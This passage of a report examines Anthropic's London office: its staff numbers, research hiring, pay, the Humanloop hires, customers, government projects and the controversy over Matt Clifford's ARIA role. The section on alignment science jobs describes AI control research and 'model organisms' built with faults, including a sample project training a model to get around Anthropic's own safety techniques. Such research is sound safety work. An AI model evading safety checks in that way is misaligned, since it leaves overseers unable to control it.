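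The main argument in favour of the newcomers is that a cluster of laboratories helps turn research into products. Researchers learn how to build advanced systems at a large company, and some leave to start their own, as former DeepMind staff have done. Investors and early customers are close by. Start-ups can also benefit as customers. Engineers from several start-ups told Nolan at the London event that they used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code or similar products every day.

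Founders can also give up start-ups to join Anthropic, as those of London-based Humanloop did in 2025. Whether Britain gains overall depends largely on how many of Anthropic's London staff eventually leave to found companies there, and most of those staff joined recently.

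## What work is done in London?

Anthropic's London staff do research and engineering, sell Claude and help customers use it, and deal with governments. Researchers made up just under a third of the office in April 2026. The evidence is good on which research jobs Anthropic wanted to fill and which clients it serves, but there is very little on how many people do each kind of work. Much of the evidence on research comes from job advertisements, which show that Anthropic intended to hire but not that it has a team in place.

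### The 60 "safety researchers"

Pip White, who runs EMEA North, wrote on LinkedIn in April 2026 that Anthropic had more than 200 employees in London, including about 60 AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). By those figures, safety researchers made up at most about 30 per cent of the London staff.

"Safety researcher" has no standard definition. Narrowly, it means someone who studies how AI models could cause harm and how to prevent it. More broadly, it could include almost anyone who trains Claude, because Anthropic describes its ordinary training work as making models both more capable and safer.

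The broader sense is more likely, so the figure of 60 is best treated as a rough count of London's researchers of all kinds. The *Financial Times* also gave a figure of 60 that month, but called them researchers, without mentioning safety. If both figures describe the same people and all of them were safety specialists, London had no researchers working on anything else, yet Anthropic was advertising there for people to do other research. In addition, its main team for one central kind of safety research was in San Francisco.

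### What the research jobs involve

Anthropic has advertised London jobs in at least three fields: alignment science, reinforcement learning and post-training.

Alignment science is experimental research on whether AI models behave as their developers intend and how they can fail to do so. In January 2026 Anthropic was recruiting people in London to work on two parts of it. One was AI control, which means keeping advanced systems harmless in unfamiliar or hostile situations. The other was stress-testing, in which researchers deliberately create models with a particular fault to study how it arises. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use. One sample project was to train a model to get around Anthropic's own safety techniques and measure how well it did.

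In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good results. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)* describes a job designing practice tasks and building software to run experiments on large groups of chips. The work would help Claude write code, operate a computer and solve mathematical problems. Anthropic said its reinforcement learning teams as a whole had contributed to every Claude model, which doesn't show how much of the work happened in London.

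Post-training turns a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant that customers can use. Reinforcement learning is one of its main methods, so post-training and reinforcement learning jobs overlap. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* sought someone in London to take models through this entire stage and deal with problems at short notice, including at weekends. This person would help make the versions of Claude that the public uses.

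The table gives the advertised pay for these jobs and for a temporary research placement, described below.

| London role | Advertised annual pay | Date of advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment science | £250,000 to £270,000 | January 2026 |
| Post-training | £270,000 to £340,000 | January 2026 |
| Reinforcement learning | £260,000 to £630,000 | May 2026 |
| Research residency | £265,000 to £375,000 | October 2026 |

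The top salary in reinforcement learning was more than twice that in alignment science. This is weak evidence that Anthropic valued safety work less, because the reinforcement learning range is so wide that it probably covers several levels of seniority, and the two January advertisements may have been out of date. The £340,000 maximum for post-training equals the top London salary that Sifted found in 2025.

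### San Francisco comes first for alignment

Anthropic told applicants for the alignment job that the team's hub was in San Francisco. Hires would have to spend at least a quarter of their time in London and travel to California occasionally. The company warned that it was "prioritizing growing our San Francisco teams", so London applicants might not hear back unless they were an unusually strong fit.

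Anthropic added that warning after April 2025, when its advertisement mentioned the San Francisco hub but not the priority. The warning was still in a copy of the advertisement on a job board in June 2026, two months after the company announced its 800-person London office. Another copy from that month, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, lacks the warning, but its wording matches the spring 2025 version, so it is probably an old text and not a sign that the policy had changed.

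San Francisco still seemed to have priority in autumn 2026, when Anthropic invited applications for a residency, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for senior people from other technical fields who want to move into AI safety. Anthropic said that most of its full-time research roles required a move to San Francisco. It preferred residents to work there too, but allowed remote work and had a separate application for Britain. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026) lists the British placement as remote, so a resident might rarely use the London office.

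The job advertisements for reinforcement learning and post-training do not include this warning. London's research staff may therefore be growing mainly in the teams that train Claude, with a smaller branch of the alignment science team.

Anthropic also supports safety research in London by people earlier in their careers. Its Fellows programme pays them to work on a project for four months, with guidance from its researchers. For the groups starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered £2,310 a week and a shared workspace in London or Berkeley, California. It is unclear how many chose London. White's figure of 60 researchers probably doesn't include fellows, since they receive a stipend.

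### Published research and the Humanloop hires

Published papers show little about what London's researchers have achieved, because Anthropic's authors usually list the company as their affiliation without naming an office. Crediting a particular paper to the London office would be guesswork without better information about its authors. The residency announcement gives the teams and backgrounds of Ethan Perez, who leads the Alignment Science team, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Alignment Stress-Testing, but doesn't say where they work.

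Anthropic's technical hires in London include Raza Habib, Peter Hayes and Jordan Burgess, whom it recruited in August 2025. The three had founded Humanloop in 2020 as a spin-out from University College London. Humanloop made software that helped businesses test and compare large language models and build them into their own products.

Most of Humanloop's engineers and researchers moved too, according to City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry*. Bowden (2025), in *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*, mentions only "several". Both descriptions could be true of a small company, but neither source gives a number.

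Humanloop told customers in July that it was closing after entering "a process to be acquired". Anthropic said it had not bought the company or its intellectual property, and Bowden describes the outcome as an "acqui-hire", in which one company takes on another's staff instead of buying the business. Anthropic therefore gained people with experience of testing AI for business customers, and did not have to maintain Humanloop's product.

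Anthropic said the Humanloop team's expertise would help with both AI safety and software tools. The two accounts don't give the new employees' jobs, so they shouldn't all be counted as safety researchers. The accounts don't give their office either, but most of them probably stayed in London, where Humanloop was based.

### Sales and customer work

In early 2026 Anthropic named three growing functions in London besides research: "go-to-market" (mainly sales and marketing), applied AI and policy. If about 60 of the 200 staff were researchers, roughly 140 did other work, but Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown of their roles.

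Chris Ciauri, who runs Anthropic's international business, credited the British team with helping companies from start-ups such as incident.io and Wordsmith to the advertising group WPP and the London Stock Exchange Group. This is good evidence that London staff work with small and large customers, though it doesn't show what they did for each.

Some British customers need little help from London. Swindon Borough Council used Claude in a tool that makes complex documents easier for people with learning disabilities to read, according to Anthropic. The council accessed Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, so it may have had little contact with Anthropic's sales staff.

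Access to Mythos probably required closer contact. Anthropic limited this general-purpose model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, after finding that it was very good at detecting security flaws in software. The model could help a bank repair weaknesses in its systems or help a criminal break in. White said on 16 April 2026 that British financial institutions would get access "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

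White's public role suggests that her London team handled at least some of the contact with the banks' senior managers. The applied AI team would be the natural choice to help the banks use the model, but Anthropic hasn't described how it divided the work. White was announcing a plan, so her comments don't show which banks received access or whether they got it on time.

### Projects with the British government

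Anthropic also does technical work for the government. In February 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with DSIT to explore how Claude could improve public services. Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that this was the government's first such agreement with an AI company, but not an exclusive one. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is voluntary and not legally binding. It doesn't commit Anthropic to hire anyone in London or the government to buy anything.

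The main practical result so far is a pilot of an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build it, initially for job seekers. The assistant is meant to give career advice, help people find training and direct them to the right services. It can remember earlier conversations, and users can control what it keeps.

Anthropic said its engineers would work alongside civil servants and developers at the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, so that the government could eventually maintain the system without the company. Anthropic didn't say which office the engineers would come from, though London would be a convenient base.

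Under the memorandum, Anthropic also continued its research with AISI, the government body that tests advanced AI models. This gives the company another reason to have technical and policy staff in London, but it's unclear how many of them take part, since AISI can test a model without help from the local office.

The cooperation isn't automatic, either. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing. The decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models. The memorandum isn't binding, so it couldn't have prevented the decision.

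### Policy staff and public figures

Matt Clifford, a British entrepreneur, is the only identifiable member of Anthropic's policy staff in London. He joined in September 2026 to lead the company's work with governments outside North America. The evidence for his location is thin, as it comes from an unnamed news report, quoted on social media by Penfrat (2026), which said the job is based in London.

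Clifford is managing director of international affairs. Some coverage called him a director of international policy, but Michael Sellitto, a former White House official, holds the similar title of Head of International Policy, according to the Milken Institute's *Michael Sellitto*.

Anthropic told The Stack, a technology news site, that Clifford reports to Tino Cuéllar, the chief global affairs officer, in a policy and global affairs team of 70 people. It didn't say how many work in London. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said its public policy team worked on subjects including model safety and transparency, export controls and infrastructure investment. London's policy staff probably work on some of these with British and European officials, but their individual duties are not public.

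Anthropic appointed Rishi Sunak a senior adviser in 2025, according to AI News (2026), and he also has a role at Microsoft. He attended Anthropic's gathering for European chief executives in May 2026, which suggests that he helps the company build relationships with business leaders. He is probably not part of the London headcount.

Clifford's appointment caused more trouble because he was still chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a publicly funded body that supports high-risk scientific research, and planned to keep that job after joining Anthropic. He had also advised Sunak and Keir Starmer on AI, written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and helped create the taskforce that became AISI.

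ARIA was also one of Anthropic's customers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* that Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called Clifford's two roles a "clear conflict of interest".

Anthropic replied on 2 September that Clifford would recuse himself from any ARIA business involving the company. It added that ARIA and the business ministry had agreed to this, and that the agency's executives, not its chair, decided purchases and programme spending (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

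This answered the worry that Clifford might steer contracts to his new employer. But ARIA's decisions could still help Anthropic indirectly, for example by favouring research that benefits Anthropic more than its competitors.

Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, less than a week after starting at Anthropic. He said he didn't want the new job to distract from ARIA's work, while *The Guardian* reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. The government asked him to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor.

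The conditions for those two months were stricter. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Onwurah's committee that Clifford should also stay out of decisions on the wider AI sector that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time and had to report to the ministry every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards.

The Next Web found no evidence or allegation that Clifford had acted improperly. His resignation from ARIA doesn't settle a broader objection from Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy. Brake argued that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution. Clifford will still know how the government thinks about AI after leaving ARIA, and his job at Anthropic is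 to deal with governments.
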